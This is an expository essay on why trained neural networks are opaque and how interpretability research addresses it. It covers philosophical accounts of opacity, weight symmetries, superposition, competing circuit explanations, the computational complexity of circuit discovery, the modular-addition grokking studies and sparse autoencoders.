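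Ratti takes the term to cover ignorance both of how a network builds its representations and of what they contain. People build the hardware, the software and the architecture, but in Humphreys's words the details of the internal representations are "constructed by the computer, not by humans". Humphreys calls these representations implicit, meaning that someone has to make inferences or transform them into another form to find out what they refer to. He also calls them distributed, meaning that each one is spread over many units.

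In the digit classifier, the input is explicit because the modeller decided what each number stands for, but no one assigned a meaning to a hidden unit's output. Ratti gives an example from psychiatry, where specialists can choose which features to measure in brain scans, such as cortical thickness, and defend each choice by the standards of their field. If a network constructs the features instead, the specialists may be unable to tell how it did so or whether the features reflect anything psychiatrists care about.

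Humphreys thought such systems could push scientists out of the centre of science. Ratti thinks this is too pessimistic because scientists keep meaningful control over other important parts of a machine learning system.

The idea of representational opacity also assumes that there are representations to find. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) warns that many attempts to interpret networks assume richer representations than anyone has established, and that their findings are therefore hard to refute and probably spurious. This matters to scientists because, on the dominant view described in *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026), people can learn about the world from a model only if it represents its target.

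Even if the warning is right, the digit classifier's modeller would still not know which patterns of ink make the network output 8. There is a fact about which patterns do this, whether or not anyone has a word for them.

### Stein and Raidl on learning

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish prediction opacity from learning opacity. Prediction opacity means not knowing which real-world patterns a trained network encodes. Learning opacity means not understanding how the weights change during training, or the larger patterns in that change, such as why one run settles quickly and another never does. Even designers who have the update rule, data, settings and code may lack this understanding. Researchers still study, for instance, why some networks fit noisy training data perfectly yet do well on new data.

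Stein and Raidl explain learning opacity by comparing training to complex natural systems. The weights correspond to the system's state, the update rule to the law by which it changes, and the training data to its environment. They then look in training for three properties that make natural systems hard to understand.

**Starting weights.** In some systems, a small difference at the start becomes a large one later. Stein and Raidl illustrate this with a formula from population biology that turns each value x into the next value, 4x(1 − x). After ten steps, a starting value of 0.51 becomes about 0.530, while 0.52 becomes about 0.996.

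For networks, Stein and Raidl's evidence is more about how the random starting weights are drawn than about their individual values. In one experiment they cite, a network learned with one spread of starting weights but not with another. In a different experiment, the choice of strategy for drawing the weights changed the test error by up to 12%. Stein and Raidl concede that this counts as sensitivity only if changing the spread is a small change. Summers and Dinneen's experiment, which made a minimal change to a single weight, is closer to the textbook meaning of sensitivity.

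**Feedback.** The right change to one weight depends on the current values of the others, and making that change alters what is right for them. A network with just two weights in a row shows the effect. Let its output be w₁w₂x, and let it train on one example, with input 1 and correct output 1. If the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², its derivatives are:

∂loss/∂w₁ = (w₁w₂ − 1)w₂  and  ∂loss/∂w₂ = (w₁w₂ − 1)w₁

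Each weight therefore affects how fast the other moves. With a small learning rate, two weights that start at 0.1 rise slowly, speed up as they grow, and settle at 1. Two that start at −0.1 settle at −1, which gives the same output. If both start at exactly 0, neither ever moves.

This case is simple enough to work out on paper. For realistic networks, researchers have struggled to find a usable theory of how individual weights move, and Stein and Raidl suggest feedback as a possible reason. Researchers therefore rely on experiments and statistics, but they may design experiments that favour the result they hope for, and the assumptions behind statistical tests seldom hold in practice.

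Both the content and the order of training data affect learning. In a study that Stein and Raidl describe, a network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. Its performance on new images depended on whether it was trained first on simple shapes, such as squares and circles, and on when the researchers switched to more varied ones. In another study, an imperceptible change to one training image reversed a network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. A modeller looking through a collection of handwritten digits could not pick out such an image.

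### Whether learning opacity is irreducible

Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible. Networks learn by adjusting starting weights in response to gradients and data, so removing these properties would fundamentally change the method. They add that it "might be a pipe dream" to look for ways to reduce opacity other than building interpretable models from the outset.

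The properties are probably permanent, but people can understand a system without removing what makes it complicated. For example, two equations describe how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall, even though no formula gives the fate of each animal. Stein and Raidl mention this example and say that finding the right level of description might be a promising way to understand networks too.

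Their evidence about starting weights explains one common way for training to go wrong, though it does not let a modeller predict every run. Glorot and Bengio found that some ways of setting these weights leave many units saturated, meaning that a unit's output hardly changes when its input does. The weights that feed such a unit receive only tiny updates, so training slows down or fails.

Training is also easier to investigate than most complex systems, such as the atmosphere, whose present state meteorologists can never measure exactly. A modeller can save every starting weight and, with repeatable software, rerun the training with one thing changed.

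Stein and Raidl also say that learning opacity is not a matter of cognitive limitation, which is hard to reconcile with the kind of understanding they say is missing. For two of the three properties, researchers lack "pragmatic understanding", the ability to foresee the general character of a result without exact calculation and to bring about the result they want. This is an ability of people, and a being with a better mind might have it. Greif points out that writers on opacity sometimes mean a property of an AI system and sometimes the situation of the people who deal with it. Stein and Raidl infer opacity in the second sense from properties of the system.

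Ramón Alvarado notes that accounts in Humphreys's tradition usually explain opacity by some limitation of the knower, such as a lack of technical skill. Opacity is essential in Humphreys's sense only if the missing knowledge is impossible to obtain. Stein and Raidl give good reasons to think that it is difficult to obtain, but not that it is impossible, so their evidence supports only the claim that the opacity may be essential.

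Even if the learning process were irreducibly opaque, that would also not settle anything about the features in a finished network. Søgaard's thought experiment shows that people can ask what the weights do without knowing where they came from. Someone who could not explain a single training step might still find a loop detector in the network. A separate obstacle is that certain questions about finished networks have been proven hard to compute.

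### Kind or degree

The best argument that learned weights differ in kind from hidden code is that only the code was written to a specification. A programmer wrote a software library's gradient routine to compute a defined quantity, so a user can check its result by hand on a small example and report any discrepancy as a bug.

Nobody decided what a hidden unit in the digit classifier should detect, so nothing it detects can count as wrong. The only written requirement is that the whole network's answers match the labels. A network that misreads a 3 fails that requirement, but the requirement does not identify which unit is at fault.

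Duede and Davey compare two programs that do the same task. In 1977, Appel and Haken used a computer to help prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. Their program checked 1,834 cases by a method they could have followed themselves, so they could say in principle which case it was working on and what it was doing. Duede and Davey then imagine a network that has learned from examples to recognise which cases four colours are enough for, and has never made a mistake. A mathematician could say which case the network was processing, but not how it was reaching its answer.

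One argument that learned weights differ from hidden code only in degree is that, in both cases, a person knows the overall procedure but not some of the lower-level steps. Sullivan can therefore treat learned weights as a deeper sort of implementation black box. Søgaard denies that networks are opaque in any special way, because every computation in a network is explicit and a computer could print it. People cannot interpret the printout because there is too much of it, and they would have the same trouble with a decision tree with a million branches.

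Human-written code can also be obscure in the way that learned weights are. Creel describes climate models that scientists have assembled from many smaller models over the years. To keep the combined model running, programmers add kludges, which are local fixes with no theoretical justification. These may change the algorithm, so that nobody knows exactly which one the program carries out, even though people wrote every line.

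Genetic programming, which Creel discusses, is an intermediate case in which a computer produces programs by recombining and randomly altering the most successful ones from the previous round. The result is ordinary code, but nobody planned it, and it can be very hard to understand. The reverse is also possible, since a person can choose weights by hand. For example, a designer can give a unit two inputs that are each 0 or 1, set both weights to 1, and have it output 1 when the total exceeds 1.5. The designer knows exactly what this unit does, which is to output 1 only when both inputs are 1.

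These examples show that the important boundary is between parts that someone made for a stated purpose and parts that a search procedure kept because they improved a score, rather than between code and weights. A kludged climate model is a mixed case. The programmer who added a fix could say what problem it was meant to solve, but may not have known how it would interact with the rest of the model. For the digit classifier's hidden units, no one ever knew even what problem each unit was there to solve.

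The learned features therefore differ in kind from the gradient routine, because the modeller has to do research to find an answer nobody has known before, whereas an answer about the routine already exists. How much remains unknown after that research is a matter of degree, and the lack of a specification does not make the ignorance permanent.

### How the terms correspond

The rival terms only roughly match. Søgaard calls the distinction between training-opacity and inference-opacity "loosely related" to Boge's. One reason is that other learning methods can have inference-opacity, while Boge reserves what-opacity for deep networks. Boge writes in a footnote, quoted in the slides *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science*, that how-opacity may concern all three of Creel's forms of transparency. Humphreys's representational opacity appears in two rows because, on Ratti's reading,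 it covers both the learning and its result.

| Terms | What the modeller knows | What the modeller may not know | Example in the digit classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation black box at a low level (Sullivan); lack of structural transparency (Creel) | What a step does and where it belongs in the program | How the code carries it out | How the library computes a gradient |
| Lack of run transparency (Creel) | The code and the settings | What happened on a particular machine with particular data | The order in which the processor added up 784 products |
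| Learning opacity (Stein and Raidl); training-opacity (Søgaard); how-opacity (Boge); part of representational opacity (Humphreys) | The update rule, the training data and the starting weights | Why training led to these weights | Why one hidden unit ended up with a large weight on a certain pixel |
| Opacity of learned weights; prediction opacity (Stein and Raidl); inference-opacity (Søgaard); what-opacity (Boge); lack of functional transparency for the learned algorithm (Creel); part of representational opacity (Humphreys) | The architecture and every weight | Which features the weights encode | Whether the network detects closed loops |

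## Mathematical reasons why weights do not reveal features

Having a network's weights does not reveal its features, partly for mathematical reasons. Many different sets of weights compute the same function, and a layer can hold more features than it has units. More than one explanation can fit even a fully known network, and finding the smallest explanation may take impossibly long in some cases.

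### Different weights, same function

Swapping two hidden units in the digit classifier, along with each unit's 784 incoming weights, bias and ten outgoing weights, changes the list of weights. The outputs stay the same, apart from rounding, because each one still adds up the same products in a different order. The 256 units can be ordered in 256! ways, a number with 507 digits. With several hidden layers, the numbers of orderings for each layer multiply, as *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes. 3Blue1Brown's smaller classifier, which has two hidden layers of 16 units, has 16! × 16! equivalent orderings, or about 4.4 × 10²⁶.

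A ReLU unit's weights and bias can also be rescaled without changing what the unit contributes to the next layer. Suppose a unit has incoming weights 0.6 and −0.2, a bias of 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 0.5. If both inputs are 1, its total is 0.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and the unit contributes 0.25. Doubling the incoming weights and the bias raises the total to 1, and halving the outgoing weight keeps the contribution at 0.25. The same works for any positive factor c, because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z).

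A layer of d ReLU units has d! orderings and d scale factors that can be changed without affecting the network's output, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026). Rescaling does not work this way for smoother activation functions such as tanh. For a tanh unit, reversing the sign of every weight into and out of it also leaves the output unchanged, as Zhao, Walters and Yu describe in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025).

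As a result, a unit's position in the list means nothing, and unit 17 in one training run has no particular connection with unit 17 in the next. The size of a unit's incoming weights also means little by itself. But these changes do not hide any features, because a unit that detected closed loops before it was moved or rescaled will still detect them afterwards. One explanation therefore covers all of these networks once the labels are adjusted.

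The equivalent change in a language model makes individual numbers harder to interpret. In a step called attention, the network compares two lists of numbers, a query and a key, by multiplying them position by position and adding the results. For the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 4), this gives 3 + 8 = 11. Rotating both by a quarter turn gives (−2, 1) and (−4, 3), and the result is still 8 + 3 = 11. Zhao and colleagues show that a matching change to the key can cancel any invertible linear mixing of the query's numbers. The first number in the query therefore need not stand for anything, since a mixture of all the query's numbers would work equally well.

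*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) makes the same point about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. A ReLU layer is different because it applies the ReLU function to each unit separately, so mixing the units first would generally change the result. This makes features somewhat more likely to line up with individual units, but does not guarantee that they will.

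Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, reordering and sign changes are the only symmetries of tanh networks. ReLU networks can have hidden symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling. For example, a ReLU unit whose incoming weights are all 0 outputs 0 whether its bias is 0 or −1, but rescaling can't change one bias into the other. In experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite, the probability that a network had no hidden symmetries increased with the width of its layers and decreased with the number of layers.

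### Spare units

If a network has more units than it needs, the features an investigator finds inside it can also change without any change in its outputs. Suppose someone adds two identical units that detect a dark top-left corner, one with outgoing weights of 1 and the other with outgoing weights of −1. Their contributions cancel, so the hidden layer now contains a feature that does not affect the outputs.

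In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) proved that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of symmetries affects hidden activity in only three ways, by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. They then examined a measurement that neuroscientists use to compare networks with brains. Researchers present the same inputs to both, calculate within each how similar the responses to each pair of inputs are, and correlate the two sets of similarities.

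The correlation depends heavily on the spare units. For almost any ten images, 44 units (10 × 9 / 2 − 1) beyond the minimum are enough to bring a ReLU network's correlation with any chosen set of similarities arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 without changing any of its outputs. A good match with a brain recording is therefore weak evidence that the network and the brain compute the same thing.

The same paper also proves that all equivalent versions of a network share certain boundaries. Each ReLU unit has a boundary between the inputs that switch it on and those that leave it off. If a boundary makes a net contribution to the bend in the network's function, every equivalent version must have at least one unit with that boundary, although the unit may switch on at the opposite side.

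A rule for choosing among the equivalent versions, such as taking the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, can remove most of the remaining freedom. For example, a unit with an incoming weight of 4 and an outgoing weight of 1 has a sum of 17, while rescaling both to 2 gives the same contribution with a sum of 8. Under conditions that Theiss and colleagues state, choosing the smallest sum eliminates the cancelling units and leaves a single pattern of similarities, in which each feature counts according to its contribution to the output. Weight decay, a common form of regularisation, penalises the same sum during training, so it may favour the more informative version, although the theorem does not prove that training reaches it.

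### Five features in two numbers

Superposition is a more direct obstacle to reading features from weights. A layer with two units can store two features without interference, one on each unit. It can store more if each feature is represented by a direction in the plane instead of by a unit, but then the directions cannot all be perpendicular to one another, so some features interfere.

Elhage and colleagues studied this with a very small network that compresses a list of feature strengths x into a shorter list h = Wx, then approximates x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and b is a list of biases. Recovering a feature's strength amounts to measuring how far h extends along that feature's direction.

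Suppose five features share two dimensions, with directions spaced 72 degrees apart like the corners of a regular pentagon. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, h points in its direction. The measurement for each of the other features is the cosine of the angle between its direction and feature 1's.

| Feature | Direction | Measurement | After adding a bias of −0.31 and applying ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
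| 1 (active) | 0° | 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | 0 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | 0 |

ReLU alone removes the negative measurements. The two neighbours each give a false signal of cos 72°, or about 0.31, which the bias reduces to zero. The bias also lowers the true signal to 0.69, but the network can correct this by making every direction vector about 1.2 times as long and the bias about −0.45. The network still loses any feature active at less than about 0.31 of full strength.

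The method can fail when two features are active together. If features 1 and 3 are both at strength 1, their directions add up to the point (0.19, 0.59). Features 1 and 3 each measure 0.19, because each largely cancels the other. Feature 2, which lies between them, measures 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. After the bias and ReLU, the output is positive only for feature 2, which is absent, and zero for features 1 and 3, which are present. No decoder could correct this from the point alone, because feature 2 at strength 0.62 with nothing else active produces the same point. Neighbouring features do not have this problem. If features 1 and 2 are both at strength 1, each measures 1.31, and the bias brings them back to 1.

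Superposition therefore helps when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. If each of the five features is independently active half the time, 81% of inputs have two or more active at once. This falls to about 8% if each is active 10% of the time, and to about 0.1% if each is active 1% of the time.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks that followed this pattern. They gave a network five features of differing importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Without ReLU, storing more features than there are dimensions never reduces the loss, because the interference adds at least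 as much loss as storing the extra features removes.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, give a formula for the share of a dimension that each feature gets. If Wᵢ is the direction vector of feature i, its capacity is:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

In the pentagon, each feature's share of a dimension is 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 2/5, so the five features use exactly two dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues analysed a network that squares each unit's total input instead of applying ReLU. The best result of training there is for the most important features to get a dimension each, less important ones to share dimensions, and the least important to be ignored.

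In that network, features can share dimensions only if their kurtosis, a measure of how much a quantity's variation comes from rare extreme values, is above 3. If a feature is usually 0 and otherwise equally likely to be some fixed value or its negative, its kurtosis is 1 divided by the fraction of the time it is active. Such features can therefore share dimensions only if they are active less than a third of the time.

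In the pentagon, the first of the two hidden numbers receives weights of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 from the five features, so it is a polysemantic unit, one that responds to several unrelated features. Anyone can decode this example because its designers chose and labelled the features. Someone studying a real network sees the hidden numbers but doesn't know how many feature directions there are or where they point. The incoming weights connect to pixels or to other units that may also be polysemantic. Researchers use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a few items from a large dictionary, to try to recover the directions.

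A large layer can also have far more features. Only n directions can be exactly perpendicular in n dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with n.

Elhage and colleagues warn that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy models. A polysemantic unit also does not prove that superposition is present. Scherlis and colleagues point out that two features in two dimensions will each affect both units if their directions are merely rotated away from the units. Each feature still has a full dimension, and an investigator who found the right rotation could separate them perfectly.

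### Two explanations for one network

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind could determine a single value for it. One can likewise ask whether only one explanation of a network fits its weights and behaviour.

Consider a network small enough to check completely. Its task is exclusive or (XOR), which means answering 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has four hidden units:

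- A = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- B = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- C = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- D = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The network calculates ½A + ½B + ½C − D, and answers 1 if the total is more than ¼.

| Inputs | A | B | C | D | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers often explain a behaviour by looking for a circuit, a subset of the units that produces the behaviour by itself when the others are set to zero. This network's four units have 16 subsets, and six of them give the right answer for all four pairs of inputs. The two smallest are A with B, and C with D. If the first is the explanation, the network checks whether either input is larger than the other; if the second is, it checks whether at least one input is 1 but not both. Both circuits have two units and make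 no mistakes, so researchers cannot choose between them by size or accuracy.

The network's formula shows that it uses both methods and adds the results. The ambiguity comes from asking for the smallest circuit that works on four inputs, and other inputs can show what each circuit leaves out. For example, with inputs of 1 and 0.6, the whole network's total is 0.4, so it answers 1, but either circuit alone gives 0.2 and answers 0.

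Training can also lead to different solutions. Theiss and colleagues trained ReLU networks with just two hidden units on XOR and found two families of solutions. Both solved the task but computed different functions, and the similarities between hidden responses in one family were nearly uncorrelated with those in the other.

Large networks have the same problem. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery is that researchers can find several distinct circuits for the same behaviour of a language model, depending on how they do the analysis. The choice of features can also depend on the method. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "scientist" feature that splits into features for Einstein, Turing and others when the researcher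 uses a larger dictionary. These two descriptions are compatible because they describe the same thing at different levels of detail. Several explanations are a serious problem only when they lead to different predictions, as the two XOR circuits do for inputs of 1 and 0.6.

### The cost of finding the smallest explanation

Checking 16 subsets by hand takes a few minutes, but the digit classifier's 256 hidden units have 2²⁵⁶ subsets, or about 10⁷⁷, so no computer could check them all. A cleverer method might work without checking every subset. Complexity theory studies whether such methods exist, by classifying problems by how the work of solving them grows with their size.

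The class P contains yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains questions for which a yes answer has a proof that an algorithm can check that quickly. "Can changing three pixels make the network stop answering 8?" is in NP, because anyone who finds such a change can prove it works by running the network once. coNP contains questions for which a no answer has such a proof.

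The class Σ₂ᵖ contains problems of deciding whether some choice works against every possible response. #P contains counting problems, such as counting the inputs that lead to a certain answer. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. On the standard assumption that P and NP differ, no algorithm for an NP-complete problem is fast in every case, and complete problems for Σ₂ᵖ are probably harder still.

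*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) used these classes to test the common belief that some models are easier to interpret than others. It considered models with inputs of 0 or 1 and a yes-or-no answer. One of the problems it studied is finding a sufficient reason, a set of input values that settles the answer whatever the other inputs are. For a black-and-white image of an 8, a sufficient reason might be 30 pixels that guarantee the network answers 8 whatever the values of the other 754.

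| Question | Network with no hidden layer | Decision tree | ReLU network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the answer? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing inputs give a yes? | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

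Every question in the table is at least as hard for networks with hidden layers as for the simpler models, which broadly supports the common belief. But some questions are also hard for models that people find easy to read. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for a decision tree, and the counting problem is #P-complete for a network that only compares one weighted sum with a threshold. The difficulty of answering a question about a model is therefore an imperfect guide to how opaque the model is.

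Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces a network's answer to one input is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Limiting the search to shallow networks does not remove the difficulty, and neither does accepting an approximate solution under any of the five definitions of approximation they tried.

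Part of a network can more easily match the full network's output on one input than on all inputs. In the XOR network, unit C alone gives the right answer for the input (1, 0), but for (1, 1) it gives a total of 1 when the correct answer is 0. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference partly explains why some published circuits looked faithful in the original tests but failed in wider ones.

Adolfi and colleagues also found problems that are easy to solve. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the answer to a given input, together with one unit in it whose removal changes that answer. The circuit may contain other units that do nothing. To find one, a researcher can switch units off one after another until the answer changes. If the network gives a different answer with everything switched off, the change must occur at some point, and finding it takes at most 256 trials for the digit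 classifier. They suggest that popular search methods, which remove one component at a time, succeed because they solve this easier problem. This would also explain why the circuits these methods find often contain unnecessary parts.

### What worst-case results leave open

A hardness proof applies to methods that must work for every network, including those that are hardest to analyse. Barceló and colleagues show hardness using the ability of ReLU networks to simulate any logical circuit, which means someone could build a network whose weights encode a very hard puzzle. The proof does not imply that training on handwritten digits produces such a network. Complexity classes also describe how the work grows with network size, which does not determine how long it takes to analyse one particular network with 256 hidden units.

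Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that an analysis less focused on the worst case would be a better guide to practice. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes them easier to analyse, but they think the evidence so far is against it because existing search methods give inconsistent results. This evidence is not strong, since a poor method can fail on an easy problem. Adolfi and colleagues also note that NP-complete questions about circuits can be translated into logic problems for which good software already exists, and this software often handles large cases well despite the worst-case limits.

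Most of the hard problems require finding the smallest explanation or one that holds for every possible input. Checking whether the digit classifier has a loop detector requires neither. Adolfi and colleagues prove that it is easy to find units that respond strongly to every example in one set and weakly to every example in another. With 1,000 images that contain loops and 1,000 that do not, the test takes about 400 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in less than a second. But someone must first think of looking for loops and collect the images, and a unit that responds to loops may still have little effect on the classifier's answer.

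## What inspection of trained networks has found

The worst-case proofs do not establish whether the features of any particular trained network are hard to find. Researchers have made the most progress with small networks trained on arithmetic, because they can check a proposed explanation against the network's behaviour on every possible input.

### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around at a limit, as hours do on a clock, where three hours after ten is one. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines a network trained to do this with a limit of 113. The network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design used in language models, with an attention step followed by 512 ReLU units. Its inputs were two numbers from 0 to 112, and its output was one of the same 113 numbers. The training examples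 covered 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

The network first memorised these examples and did badly on other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. The modellers had the design, the data, every weight and every correct answer, but they did not know how the network added.

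They worked it out from the weights. The network places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It then combines the values for a and b according to two standard formulas from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

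The results give the position of a + b on the circle. Wrapping around needs no extra step, because a full turn returns to the same point. For each possible answer c, the network calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.

A single circle barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network widens the gap by adding the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, the wrong answer totals about 1.4 and the right answer totals 5.

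A weighted sum of these five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, and 433 of the 512 units closely followed a formula with a single frequency. A formula can fit a network's activity without describing how the network works, so Nanda and colleagues altered the network and measured the loss. A network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of 4.73.

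| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the activity of the 433 units with the fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the five sines and cosines | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Removing the ten directions destroyed the network's ability to add. Removing everything else improved it, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise.

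By tracking the five frequencies during training, Nanda and colleagues found that the network's method developed gradually between about pass 1,400 and pass 9,400, while its performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. Performance jumped only afterwards, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers. Networks trained without weight decay or some other regularisation did not reach this stage. In this case, regularisation made the network easier to understand because it left fewer frequencies and less memorised material.

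The network's dimensions imply about 227,000 parameters, slightly more than the digit classifier has, so a network of that size is not necessarily too large to understand. However, the analysis took a lot of manual work, and modular addition has an exact mathematical structure that handwriting lacks. Four more networks, trained from different random seeds, used the same method but different circles. One used frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Even someone who knew the method could not have learned these frequencies from the code.

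### Disagreement about the same task

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. One version had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which gives both numbers the same weight whatever they are. Both reached 100% accuracy and usually placed the numbers on circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that they then used different methods to add them. The network with ordinary attention seemed to use the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues named the Clock. They called the other method the Pizza.

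The Pizza method finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. On a 12-hour clock face, 12 and 1, 10 and 3, and 6 and 7 all add up to 1 o'clock, and the midpoints of all three pairs lie on one straight line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the midpoint usually identifies the answer. The method fails when the numbers are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because the midpoint is then the centre of the clock whatever the sum. A Pizza network needs several circles to make up for this. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of their example, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, compared with 100% for the Clock example.

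They then trained many networks with attention between constant and ordinary. As attention moved toward ordinary, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched later. The design therefore influenced which method the networks learned, but nobody could have worked out the method from the design without this experiment, and accuracy was perfect with either method.

Many networks fitted neither description. Among the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy, only 34.31% arranged the numbers in circles by the paper's strict measure. For networks with two, three and four layers, the shares were 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves. Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these for later.

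McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out one more general method. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and only the right answer belongs to all the groups. Remainders can identify a whole number below 91 in a similar way. If the number leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The networks' groups are looser, because their members are similar rather than equivalent.

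Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the distinction between the Clock and the Pizza. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and examined all the units with the same frequency together. In both networks, the units' activity formed the flat disc of midpoints that was thought to occur only in the Pizza. They also trained hundreds of new networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each unit most. On a measure of how much these patterns differed, the two attention designs were only 0.024 apart, while a simpler network without attention was 0.097 from one and 0.124 from the other. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

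This is good evidence that the hidden layers are alike, but Zhong and colleagues had also measured the outputs. They used a scale from 0 to 1, where a low score means the outputs depend strongly on the gap between the two numbers. Their Pizza example scored 0.17 and their Clock example 0.85. A shared disc does not by itself explain that difference. More than two years later, specialists with the same weights and only 3,481 possible inputs to consider still disagreed about whether the networks used one method or two.

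When researchers looked for circles in networks trained on modular multiplication, every frequency seemed to be present at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock*, a June 2026 workshop paper, traces this to the use of a mathematical transform suited to addition. In arithmetic modulo 7, which keeps only the remainder after division by 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. The third power is 6 and the fifth is 5, so one can multiply 6 by 5 by adding 3 and 5. The sum is 8, which wraps around to 2 because the powers repeat every six steps. The second power of 3 is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2, as does 6 × 5 = 30. When the paper's analysis put the numbers in order of their powers, only a few frequencies remained, and the network turned out to multiply by adding on a circle.

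In Humphreys's terms, this was plain opacity, not essential opacity. The weights had not changed, but people had lacked a suitable way of looking at them. A network can still have more than one good description, as the XOR network did. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), Méloux and colleagues listed every candidate explanation for small networks trained on toy tasks and usually found several good ones, and even a single circuit could have more than one interpretation.

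### How a sparse autoencoder works

Nobody can test every input to a language model or write down the correct features in advance. Superposition adds to the difficulty because the features may not line up with units. Researchers therefore often use sparse autoencoders. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to read networks, describes the standard procedure.

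A researcher runs the language model on a large collection of text and records the activity at one layer, which gives a list of numbers h for each token. An encoder converts h into a list z that is several times longer but consists mostly of zeros. Each item in z has a direction in the layer, and together these directions make up the dictionary. A decoder multiplies each direction by the strength of its item and adds up the results to get ĥ, an approximation of h. Training reduces:

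‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The left-hand term penalises errors in rebuilding the activity, and the right-hand term penalises using many items or large strengths. The researcher sets λ to balance them. A popular alternative has no λ and keeps only the k strongest items for each token, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

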